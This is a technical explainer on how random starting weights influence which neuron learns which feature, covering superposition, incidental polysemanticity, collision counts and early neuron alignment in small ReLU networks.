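# How Weight Initialisation Affects Which Neuron Learns Each Feature

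## Features, neurons and why the starting weights might matter

Weight initialisation sets the numbers that a neural network starts from before training. Software normally draws them at random. This draw is known to affect how quickly a network trains and whether it trains at all. It may also influence which unit inside the network comes to respond to which property of the input, and whether two unrelated properties end up on the same unit. This matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, because a unit that responds to one property is far easier to study than a unit that responds to several.

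### Neurons, training and the random start

A neural network passes its input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a further number called its bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Most of the work below uses ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron $j$ therefore has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, where $x$ is the input, $w_j$ is the list of incoming weights and $b_j$ is the bias. The neuron passes its activation to the next layer through its outgoing weights.

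Training sets all these weights and biases. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates the small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what a neuron in a middle layer should respond to; that results from the training steps, which depend on the starting weights.

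D2L's textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* demonstrates why the starting weights have to be random. If every neuron in a layer begins with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they all compute the same activation, receive the same gradient and change by the same amount at every step, so a layer of 256 neurons behaves like a single neuron. In the chapter's test on a layer of 16 neurons, the gradients of any two neurons differed by 0.00 with constant weights. With random weights, the largest difference was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software library.

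The standard recipes control only the spread of the random starting weights. He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU, gives each weight a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the neuron, so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through many layers. D2L's ten-layer image classifier never got past 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, when its weights were drawn from a much narrower distribution, but it reached about 86% with He initialisation. Chance determines which neurons start out more responsive to which properties of the input, through the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run.

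### One neuron, several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that is useful for the task and that the network comes to represent, such as a curved edge or a dog's head. The term is hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the third, that a feature is a property that any sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

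A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found good candidates in the image classifier InceptionV1, including neurons that respond to curves in one orientation. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sets a stricter test for polysemantic neurons, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation alters the network's behaviour in connection with each of the concepts.

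A network is harder to interpret when its neurons each respond to several features, because researchers interpret networks largely by reading their weights. A strong positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron plainly means that a wheel counts as evidence for a car. But Olah and colleagues point out that if each neuron has five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which can't be considered one at a time.

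### Too few dimensions, or an accident of the start

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a layer has more features to represent than it has neurons. The activations of a layer with $m$ neurons form a point in an $m$-dimensional space, and researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The direction of feature $i$ is its encoding $W_i$, the list of weights from the feature to each neuron. At most $m$ directions can all be orthogonal to one another, so a layer that represents more than $m$ features must use some directions that are not orthogonal. This is called superposition.

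Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in very small networks. Their model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and approximates the original list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

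Two opposing terms explain the pattern. Without the final ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 ,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first term falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second, interference, rises whenever two encodings overlap, and in a purely linear network it makes extra features never worth having. The ReLU changes the balance, because an overlap of negative sign yields a negative output, which the ReLU sets to zero. On an input that contains only one feature, such an overlap is free.

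The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension with weights $+1$ and $-1$. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network errs only when both are present, because they cancel out. Its expected error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores one feature and treats the other as always absent, so sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

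Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into an account of scarce resources. They defined the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model, which uses squared activations instead of ReLU, the loss is lowest when the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share. Features share dimensions in this model only when their values are heavy-tailed, with a kurtosis above the normal distribution's 3. Features that are rarely present often meet that condition.

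On this account, features share neurons because there are too few neurons, so a layer with at least as many neurons as features has no need for sharing, since every feature could have capacity 1. Lecomte and colleagues argued in the 2023 research report *Incidental polysemanticity* that neurons in such a layer can still become polysemantic. Some randomly weighted neurons happen to correlate slightly with a useful feature, and gradient descent amplifies the correlation. If one neuron happens to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes at the start, it may still represent both at the end of training. Incidental polysemanticity is sharing that results from random starting weights and training dynamics even though there are enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute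 activations. In the terms of Scherlis and colleagues, two features that settle on one neuron with opposite signs have capacity 1/2 each, while another neuron goes unused.

The two causes can operate in the same network, and a polysemantic neuron does not by itself reveal which one produced it. Barez and colleagues therefore still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* attributes a substantial share of observed cases to superposition, but gives as one of the most likely alternatives that training stops at good but suboptimal solutions that mix unrelated features. Terminology can also obscure the distinction. Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping, recoverable directions, so two features in opposite directions would qualify even in a layer with half its dimensions unused. The two causes differ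 in the number of features relative to the number of dimensions.

The number of neurons also limits what initialisation can achieve. In a layer of six neurons, no choice of starting weights can give seven features a neuron each, though it might affect which features share. If the layer has more neurons than features, different starting weights could in principle have led to a different outcome.

### Rotated features and the privileged basis

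A neuron can also look polysemantic when features neither outnumber the neurons nor overlap. For example, suppose two neurons encode two features as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that each neuron represents one feature. If both encodings are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the encodings are still at right angles and both features still have a capacity of 1. No information is lost, and reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron.

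In some parts of a network, such a rotation makes no difference. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, the coordinates change but the model computes exactly what it did before. Asking what a single coordinate represents therefore makes sense only where there is a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network or its training makes individual neurons special.

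An activation function that acts on each neuron separately has this effect. For example, applying ReLU to $(1, -1)$ and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, while rotating first and then applying ReLU gives about $(1.41, 0)$. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical lemma that the only invertible linear maps that can be applied before or after ReLU with the same result are reorderings of the neurons, rescalings of single neurons by positive factors, and combinations of the two. The gated layers of language models such as LLaMA and Qwen also allow sign changes, but not general rotations.

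An L1 penalty on the activations also encourages features to align with individual neurons. The encodings $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same length, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.41, so the penalty favours the first, which lies along one neuron's axis. The compressed layer in the 2022 toy models has neither an activation function nor such a penalty, so its pentagon can lie at any angle. Those models are therefore better evidence about overlapping directions than about individual neurons.

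A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and sometimes the task favours a solution in which they don't. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. A natural solution is to approximate the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$ and take their difference. The neurons in this solution respond to both inputs, so anyone who expects an $x$ neuron and a $y$ neuron will call them polysemantic.

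### Permutation symmetry and three different aims

Reordering is the symmetry most directly relevant to which neuron learns which feature. Suppose a layer contributes $\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$ to the next one, where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $a_j$ holds the outgoing weights of neuron $j$. Swapping neurons 3 and 8, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the network computes the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey this permutation symmetry and related ones in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ such reorderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), or 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

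The loss therefore doesn't depend on whether neuron 3 or neuron 8 learns the dog feature. If all neurons' starting weights are drawn from the same distribution, each neuron is equally likely to learn it, and under plain gradient descent only their starting weights distinguish them.

Someone who wants to influence which neuron learns each feature might have any of three easily confused goals. The most modest is to keep different features on different neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect this goal, since a layer with one feature per neuron still has one feature per neuron in any order.

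A second aim is for each neuron to learn the same feature in every run, so that neuron 3 is the dog neuron whatever the seed. This would help when comparing two trained networks neuron by neuron, but permutation symmetry makes it difficult. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) changes the architecture, for example by using sparse connections, so that neurons are no longer interchangeable.

The hardest goal is to make a chosen neuron learn a chosen feature. This requires knowing the feature before training starts and having a way to steer it to that neuron.

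Avoiding shared neurons requires only separation, which neither consistency across runs nor planned placement guarantees. A procedure that puts dogs and aeroplanes together on neuron 3 in every run is consistent, and a dog feature placed on neuron 3 as planned may still share it with aeroplanes. Conversely, two runs can both end with one feature per neuron even if no feature is on the same neuron in both.

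There are four kinds of proposals for keeping features on separate neurons. The first replaces the usual independent random starting weights with structured ones, which start features on different neurons, or sparse ones, which give each neuron few nonzero weights. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) proposed the second, negative starting biases, which keep a neuron inactive at first unless its input is strong. The third is to widen the layer, which provides more neurons for the same features, so fewer features start on the same one. The fourth changes neurons during training, either by splitting a shared neuron into two slightly different copies or by re-initialising the weights of a neuron that contributes almost nothing.

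## How the largest starting weight wins, and when two features collide

All four kinds of proposal assume that the starting weights help determine which features share a neuron. The clearest support comes from a network so simple that a few equations describe its training. *Incidental polysemanticity*, posted in November 2023, introduced the network and presented an L1 penalty as one cause of sharing. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) added a second cause, noise in the hidden layer.

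### A network with spare neurons

The network receives a list of $n$ feature values $x$, passes it through a hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and tries to reproduce the list at the output. The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are features, so $m \ge n$. The output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(WW^{T}x).$$

The network uses the same weights $W$ to encode and decode the features. Row $W_i$ is the encoding of feature $i$, and its entry $W_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. The network has no biases. The ReLU acts only on the output, so hidden activations can be negative. Every training example contains exactly one feature, with the value 1.

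When the input contains only feature $i$, the hidden activations are $W_i$, and output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)$. A perfect answer has 1 at output $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so each encoding must have length 1 and no two encodings can have a positive inner product.

Different arrangements meet these conditions. Each feature can have its own neuron with a weight of 1. Two features can also share a neuron, for example with a weight of $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for aeroplanes, because the output ReLU removes negative overlaps. A neuron can therefore hold no features, one or two. With 256 features and 256 neurons, pairing every feature would leave half the neurons unused.

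Both arrangements reproduce the data perfectly, and both have the same L1 penalty because every encoding consists of a single weight of size 1. The loss therefore doesn't favour separate neurons. The starting weights and the path training takes determine which arrangement results.

Each starting weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each encoding has a length of order 1. *Incidental polysemanticity* argues that two of the model's simplifications are mostly harmless. The first is that the same weights encode and decode; separate weights would become similar during training if they started small. The second is that each feature is a single input coordinate; features that were orthogonal directions would lead to the same training dynamics after a fixed linear transformation.

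### Three terms in the gradient

The loss is

$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big],$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights in the encoding and $\lambda$ is the strength of the L1 penalty. Since the hidden activations for feature $i$ equal $W_i$, a penalty on activations is here also a penalty on weights. Apart from the penalty and the ReLU inside the second term, this is the loss that Elhage and colleagues used to explain superposition, with all features equally important.

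Gradient descent with very small steps changes each encoding at the rate

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt}=(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,W_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,W_j-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(W_i),$$

after a rescaling of time and $\lambda$ that absorbs factors of 4. Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces. Feature benefit lengthens an encoding that is shorter than 1, in proportion to each weight. Interference reduces positive overlaps between encodings. Regularisation moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, however large or small the weight is.

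### The race within one encoding

With interference left out, each feature's encoding changes independently of the others. For a nonzero weight,

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt}=(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}|-\lambda .$$

The growth is proportional to the weight, while the reduction is constant. They balance at the threshold

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}.$$

Weights larger than $\theta$ grow and smaller ones shrink.

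Suppose an encoding has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.70, which leaves $1-0.70=0.30$. If $\lambda$ is 0.12, the threshold is $0.12/0.30=0.40$, so the two larger weights grow and the smallest shrinks. The table also gives the result of one step of length 1, which is much longer than a real training step.

| Weight at the start | Rate of change | Weight after the step | New rate of change |
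|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| 0.50 | +0.03 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.27 | −0.06 |

After the step, the encoding is longer and the threshold has risen to 0.57. The middle weight, which was growing, is now below the threshold. Further steps reduce the two smaller weights to zero, and the largest settles near 0.93, where the feature benefit balances the penalty. With a smaller $\lambda$, the largest weight would end closer to 1.

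The order of the weights can't change. If we subtract the equation for one weight from the equation for another, $\lambda$ cancels, and the gap between them grows at the rate $(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ times its current size. As long as the encoding is shorter than 1, a positive gap therefore widens, so the largest starting weight stays the largest even if its initial lead is tiny. In these winner-take-all dynamics, the largest weight grows and suppresses the others until it is the only one left, and the feature ends up on that neuron.

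The threshold keeps removing weights because it follows the weights that are left. The length of an encoding soon changes only slowly, and setting its rate of change to zero gives $1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\approx\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1/\lVert W_i\rVert^2$. If we put this into the formula for the threshold, $\lambda$ cancels again:

$$\theta\approx\frac{\sum_k W_{ik}^2}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}.$$

This is an average of the remaining weights in which larger weights count for more. The smallest weights are always below the average, so they shrink. As they disappear, the average rises, and weights that were above it fall below it and start to shrink too. This continues until only one weight is left.

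The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, determines how long this takes. *Incidental polysemanticity* proves that, for a random start and without interference, the sum of absolute weights stays near its initial size, of order $\sqrt{m}$, until about time $1/(\lambda\sqrt{m})$. It then falls as $1/(\lambda t)$ and is of order 1 from about time $1/\lambda$. An encoding of length 1 with $m'$ equal weights has an absolute sum of $\sqrt{m'}$, so the number of remaining weights falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)^2$. For the values used in the paper's numerical simulation, 100,000 neurons and $\lambda = 0.00001$, this formula gives about 10,000 remaining weights at time 1,000, about 100 at time 10,000, and one at time 100,000.

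A commenter on the report asked why the L1 penalty was necessary. They argued that two features with opposite signs can share a neuron without increasing the loss, with or without the penalty, so removing it should leave an even more complicated mixture in which every neuron responds to many features. The reply was that every neuron would indeed have a nonzero weight for every feature, but that only the penalty gives this hidden layer a privileged basis, since the layer has no activation function. The commenter accepted this. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that L1 penalties on activations are not common and are not the main reason individual neurons are special in modern networks.

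### Counting collisions

A collision happens when two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. Wherever the largest weight of the dog feature happens to be, the largest weight of the aeroplane feature is equally likely to be on any of the $m$ neurons. The two collide with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{2m}.$$

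The birthday problem uses the same calculation. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. Likewise, 23 features in a layer of 365 neurons are more likely than not to include a colliding pair, even though the layer has hundreds of spare neurons.

If the layer's width $m$ is only a few times the number of features $n$, a constant fraction of its neurons will have collisions. Collisions become rare only when $m$ approaches $n^2$. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that at this width, with high probability, every feature starts with a neuron of its own.

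### Benign and malign collisions

What happens after a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. Suppose the encodings of dogs and aeroplanes have become sparse and share only neuron $k$. Their inner product is then $W_{ik}W_{jk}$.

If the signs are opposite, the product is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the interference term disappears. In this benign collision, both weights keep growing and the neuron ends up representing both features, with no remaining error that could separate them later.

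If the signs are equal, the product is positive and each feature causes a false signal at the other's output, which is a malign collision. Interference shrinks $W_{ik}$ at the rate $W_{ik}W_{jk}^2$ and $W_{jk}$ at the rate $W_{ik}^2W_{jk}$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the rates are 0.20 for the larger and 0.32 for the smaller. The smaller weight shrinks faster, so the imbalance grows, and soon one weight, or sometimes both, reaches zero. A feature whose weight has reached zero can still settle on another neuron where it has a sizeable weight, unless the penalty has already removed that weight too.

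Since the starting weights are symmetric around zero, opposite signs occur in half of all collisions. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2}{2m}\times\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

This step combines the race, which the theory describes without interference, with an informal argument about interference. This is justified because interference is weak at first. Two random encodings have an inner product of typical size $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the total interference on one encoding is of order $n/m$, while feature benefit is of order 1. Interference is therefore much smaller than feature benefit when the layer is much wider than the number of features. When $m$ equals $n$, the two are similar in size, so the approximation is least reliable where collisions are most frequent. Positive overlaps also shrink exponentially, because the interference terms of both encodings reduce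 them, and this helps the approximation.

Lecomte and colleagues had no firm theoretical result for all three forces together. They could not calculate how likely the largest weight is to stay the largest throughout training, because a malign collision with a third feature can reduce it and let another weight overtake it. They still considered the largest starting weight the most likely winner. They proposed studying the case where $\lambda$ is very small. Interference would then act much faster than the penalty, so one could perhaps assume that no positive overlaps remain during the race.

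### What the experiment measured

To test the predicted count, Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of shared neurons followed the $n^2/m$ trend, and the factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate. All weights ended at 0 or close to $1$ or $-1$, so the weights made it clear which neurons were shared. The table below gives the formula's predictions for several widths in this range.

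| Neurons $m$ | Expected collisions | Predicted shared neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 | 25% |
| 512 | 63.8 | 32 | 6.3% |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2,048 | 15.9 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 | 0.1% |

At the narrowest width, half of all features would share a neuron. Even with sixteen neurons per feature, about eight of the 256 features would.

The formula counts pairs of features, so it can count the same neuron more than once. If three features have their largest weights on one neuron, they form three colliding pairs. If two of those weights are positive and one is negative, two of the pairs are benign, but both share the same neuron. Such triples are rare in a layer of 4,096 neurons but common in a layer of 256, where the expected 127.5 collisions involve only about 68 neurons, and the roughly 64 pairs with opposite signs are on only about 40.

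If the starting weights alone determined which neuron learned each feature, the formula would therefore predict too many shared neurons in narrow layers. It still holds up, probably because features displaced by malign collisions settle on other neurons and create new sharing there. In a perfect solution, each neuron has room for one positive and one negative feature, so there are $2m$ places. If 256 features were assigned at random to the 512 places of the narrowest layer, with at most one in each, the expected number of shared neurons would be $32{,}640/511$, or about 64, which agrees with the simple formula.

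The agreement confirms that features share neurons at the rate expected from chance when there are neurons to spare. It does not show that the largest starting weight decides which neuron learns a feature, because any process that distributes features randomly over these places would produce about the same number of shared neurons. That claim rests mainly on the equations for the race. A more direct test would record which neuron has the largest starting weight for each feature and check whether the same neuron represents that feature after training.

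This sharing depends on the initial weights and the path of training, so *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that it may be possible to prevent or undo it without changing the architecture, for example by splitting shared neurons.

### Features that occur together

Benign collisions do not increase the loss in this model, partly because no training example contains two features. The commenter who questioned the penalty thought the result was very sensitive to this choice. If each feature were present independently with a large enough probability, some examples would contain both dogs and aeroplanes. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, probably to zero if the features were frequent enough and training lasted long enough.

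Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs cancel out when both are present. If they occur together with probability $q$, sharing adds $2q$ to the expected loss.

The reply accepted that the assumption mattered but defended it as fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. Winner-take-all dynamics should then dominate most of the time. For rare features, the small increase in loss from sharing supports this. If each feature is present in 1% of examples, independently of the other, both are present in one example out of 10,000, and sharing adds only 0.0002 to the expected loss. Both sides agreed that someone should measure the effect, and the commenter wanted a version of the model that could vary how often features occur together.

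The equations also suggest that longer training may not be enough. The weights on a neuron affect the output only through products such as $W_{ik}W_{jk}$. Once the penalty has reduced every weight on a spare neuron to zero, a slight change to any one of them leaves the output unchanged to first order, whichever features are present. The gradient of the reconstruction error is therefore exactly zero for that neuron, and the penalty returns any tiny weight to zero. A feature could no longer move there even if sharing caused frequent errors. Joint occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while both encodings still had nonzero weights on other neurons. In this model, then, more frequent joint occurrence should reduce sharing much more if it takes effect before about time $1/\lambda$ than if it does so later.

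The nearest later result on joint occurrence goes in the opposite direction, but it concerns a different kind of network. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied sparse autoencoders, wide auxiliary networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Under simplifying assumptions, they showed that the best sparse autoencoder mixes more features when those features often occur together. The autoencoder has a limited number of units and can activate only a few at once, and representing two such features with one unit uses less of that capacity than using two separate units.

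In one of their examples, an autoencoder with three units, at most two of them active at once, had to represent four concepts, each present 20% of the time. Although it started with nearly one concept per unit, training rotated the units into mixtures because the best solution was polysemantic. Mixtures gave a lower reconstruction error than unmixed units could achieve with the same number active.

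This shows that the effect of joint occurrence depends on what else training limits or penalises, but it doesn't settle the dispute about Lecomte and colleagues' model, which has enough neurons for every feature and no fixed limit on how many may be active. An L1 penalty on activations can also favour merging. If two features always occurred together and had separate neurons, they would produce two activations of 1 and a penalty of $2\lambda$. If both had a weight of 0.71 on one neuron, its activation would be 1.41, both outputs would still be 1, and the penalty would be only $1.41\lambda$. Frequent joint occurrence could therefore discourage features from sharing a neuron with opposite signs, but encourage them to share one with equal signs if they nearly always appear together.

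### A hidden layer without a ReLU

Pavan Katta, another commenter, asked whether the features in the model lined up with individual neurons. If they didn't, the result would have little bearing on neurons, and Katta suggested that a demonstration with an activation function in the hidden layer and more neurons than features would be more principled. The reply cited the final weights, which were all 0 or close to $\pm1$. Each encoding therefore lay along a single neuron's axis, so the penalty had aligned the features with neurons, which an activation function would otherwise have to do.

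A hidden ReLU would also change which collisions are benign. In the model, dogs and aeroplanes can share a neuron because its activation can have either sign, positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes. A ReLU would set the negative activation to zero, losing the information that an aeroplane was present.

Features could share a ReLU neuron harmlessly for other reasons. *Incidental polysemanticity* gives the example of two features that never occur in the same context, so later parts of the network can use the context to tell them apart. The estimate that half of all collisions are benign is based on the signs of the weights, so it would not apply to that case. The argument about unlucky starts would still apply if training strengthened whichever neuron initially matched a feature best, but the number of lasting collisions would depend on the data and the rest of the network.

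### Noise in place of the penalty

Noise, like an L1 penalty, can concentrate a feature on one neuron. Bricken and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training networks to handle random noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire sparsely and specialise in the features of the data that vary most. Lecomte and colleagues later identified noise in the hidden layer as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity.

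The shape of the noise matters, and the relevant kind has negative excess kurtosis, which means that values far from the average are rarer than in a normal distribution with the same variance. The simplest example is noise that takes only the values $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, with equal probability. Its kurtosis is 1, compared with 3 for the normal distribution, so its excess kurtosis is $-2$. These figures describe the noise added to the neurons. Scherlis and colleagues looked instead at the feature values, and found that features shared dimensions only when the kurtosis of those values was above 3.

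If $\xi_k$ is the noise on neuron $k$, the noise that reaches output $i$ before the ReLU is $\sum_k W_{ik}\xi_k$. When the noise on different neurons is independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, this sum has the variance

$$\sigma^2\lVert W_i\rVert^2$$

and the excess kurtosis

$$\kappa\,\frac{\sum_k W_{ik}^4}{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}.$$

An encoding of length 1 receives the same noise variance whether it uses one neuron or many. The noise's excess kurtosis is $\kappa$ if all the weight is on one neuron, but only $\kappa/100$ if the weight is spread evenly over 100. In the two-valued example, one neuron transmits noise of exactly $\pm\sigma$, while a hundred together produce almost normally distributed noise that is occasionally much larger.

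This difference affects the expected squared error only because of the output ReLU. Without the ReLU, the error would depend only on the variance. Suppose that feature $j$ is absent and that the feature present has an overlap of $-\sigma$ with it. Output $j$ is then wrong only when the noise exceeds $\sigma$. Two-valued noise from a single neuron never exceeds $\sigma$, but normally distributed noise of the same variance sometimes does, leaving a squared error of about 7.5% of $\sigma^2$. For a fixed negative overlap, the concentrated encoding therefore gives a lower error, even without an L1 penalty. With positive excess kurtosis, the tail comparison would reverse, since spreading the weight would dilute the extreme values.

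Noise can also give a shared neuron a slightly lower loss than separate ones, at least when the two features never occur together. If dogs and aeroplanes have separate neurons, noise on the aeroplane neuron is positive half the time and causes an average squared error of $\sigma^2/2$ at the aeroplane output whenever a dog is present. If they share a neuron with opposite signs, the dog lowers the total at the aeroplane output by 1. Two-valued noise with $\sigma$ below 1 can't raise that total above zero, so this error disappears.

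These calculations compare finished encodings and don't describe how training reaches them from a random start, so they don't prove that noise lets the largest starting weight win. Shi and colleagues similarly limit the conclusion of the work as a whole, which is that a penalty or noise can preserve an accidental overlap in stylised settings.

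## Early competition in networks trained without an L1 penalty

The race that Lecomte and colleagues described occurs under an L1 penalty on activations, which is uncommon. Work on small networks suggests that starting weights also affect which neuron learns each feature without this penalty, but often through a different kind of competition.

The weights can be arranged in a table with one row for each feature and one column for each neuron. In the L1 race, the weights in each row compete, so neurons compete for each feature. Each feature ends up with one neuron, though one neuron can end up with more than one feature. With 11 features and 512 neurons, this leaves at most 11 neurons in use. Weights can also compete within a column, so that features compete inside each neuron. Each neuron then ends up with one feature, but many neurons can share the same feature. This can leave all 512 neurons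 in use, an average of about 46.5 per feature.

### Directions turn before neurons grow

Much of the theory concerns early alignment, a phase at the start of training in which neurons change direction but hardly grow. It occurs in two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights. Take a network with a single output,

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

which learns $n$ examples $x_k$ with targets $y_k$ under a squared loss. The change in neuron $j$ depends on the vector

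$$D_j=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,w_j\cdot x_k>0}\big(y_k-f(x_k)\big)\,x_k .$$

This sum contains only the examples that activate the neuron, each weighted by the network's remaining error on it. Suppose that the output weight $a_j$ starts with the same size as the length of $w_j$, a common simplification that training then preserves. If $u_j$ is the direction of $w_j$ and $s_j$ is the sign of $a_j$, then

$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=s_j\big[D_j-(u_j\cdot D_j)\,u_j\big],\qquad \frac{d\lVert w_j\rVert}{dt}=s_j\,(u_j\cdot D_j)\,\lVert w_j\rVert .$$

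The length of $w_j$ appears only in the second equation. A tiny neuron therefore turns as fast as a large one, but it takes a long time to grow. For example, suppose a neuron with a positive output weight has length 0.001 and starts at right angles to $D_j$, which has length 1 and stays fixed. After 3 units of time, the neuron points within 6 degrees of $D_j$, but its length is still only 0.01. It reaches length 1 after about 7.6 units.

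While all the neurons are this small, the network's output is close to zero. $D_j$ then depends only on the data and on which examples activate neuron $j$, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron turns until it lines up with the vector that its active examples produce.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that for a broad class of datasets, almost all neurons either align early in training with one of a limited number of directions or become inactive on every example. This takes a time of order $\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the scale of the starting weights. Researchers have worked out the whole course of training mostly for datasets with only one or two such directions. The main theorem assumes that the function each neuron ascends during alignment has no saddle points, where a neuron could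 remain indefinitely.

So the neurons gather into groups before the loss has fallen noticeably. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) reports that in experiments these groups mostly persist for the rest of training.

### Where each neuron goes, and why some go dead

The sign of a neuron's output weight and the examples that activate it at initialisation determine the direction it aligns with. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) derived this result in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* for a classifier with positive and negative examples. They assumed that examples with the same label point in broadly similar directions and examples with different labels point in broadly opposite ones.

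A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. If at least one positive example activates it at the start, it ends up responding to all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Neurons with negative output weights do the reverse.

A neuron with a positive output weight may instead start out responding only to negative examples. Its weight vector then turns away from them, and on the way the neuron may begin to respond to a positive example, which pulls the weight vector towards it. Otherwise, the neuron ends up where no example activates it. It is then called dead, because its ReLU outputs zero on every example, so its gradient is zero and it never changes again.

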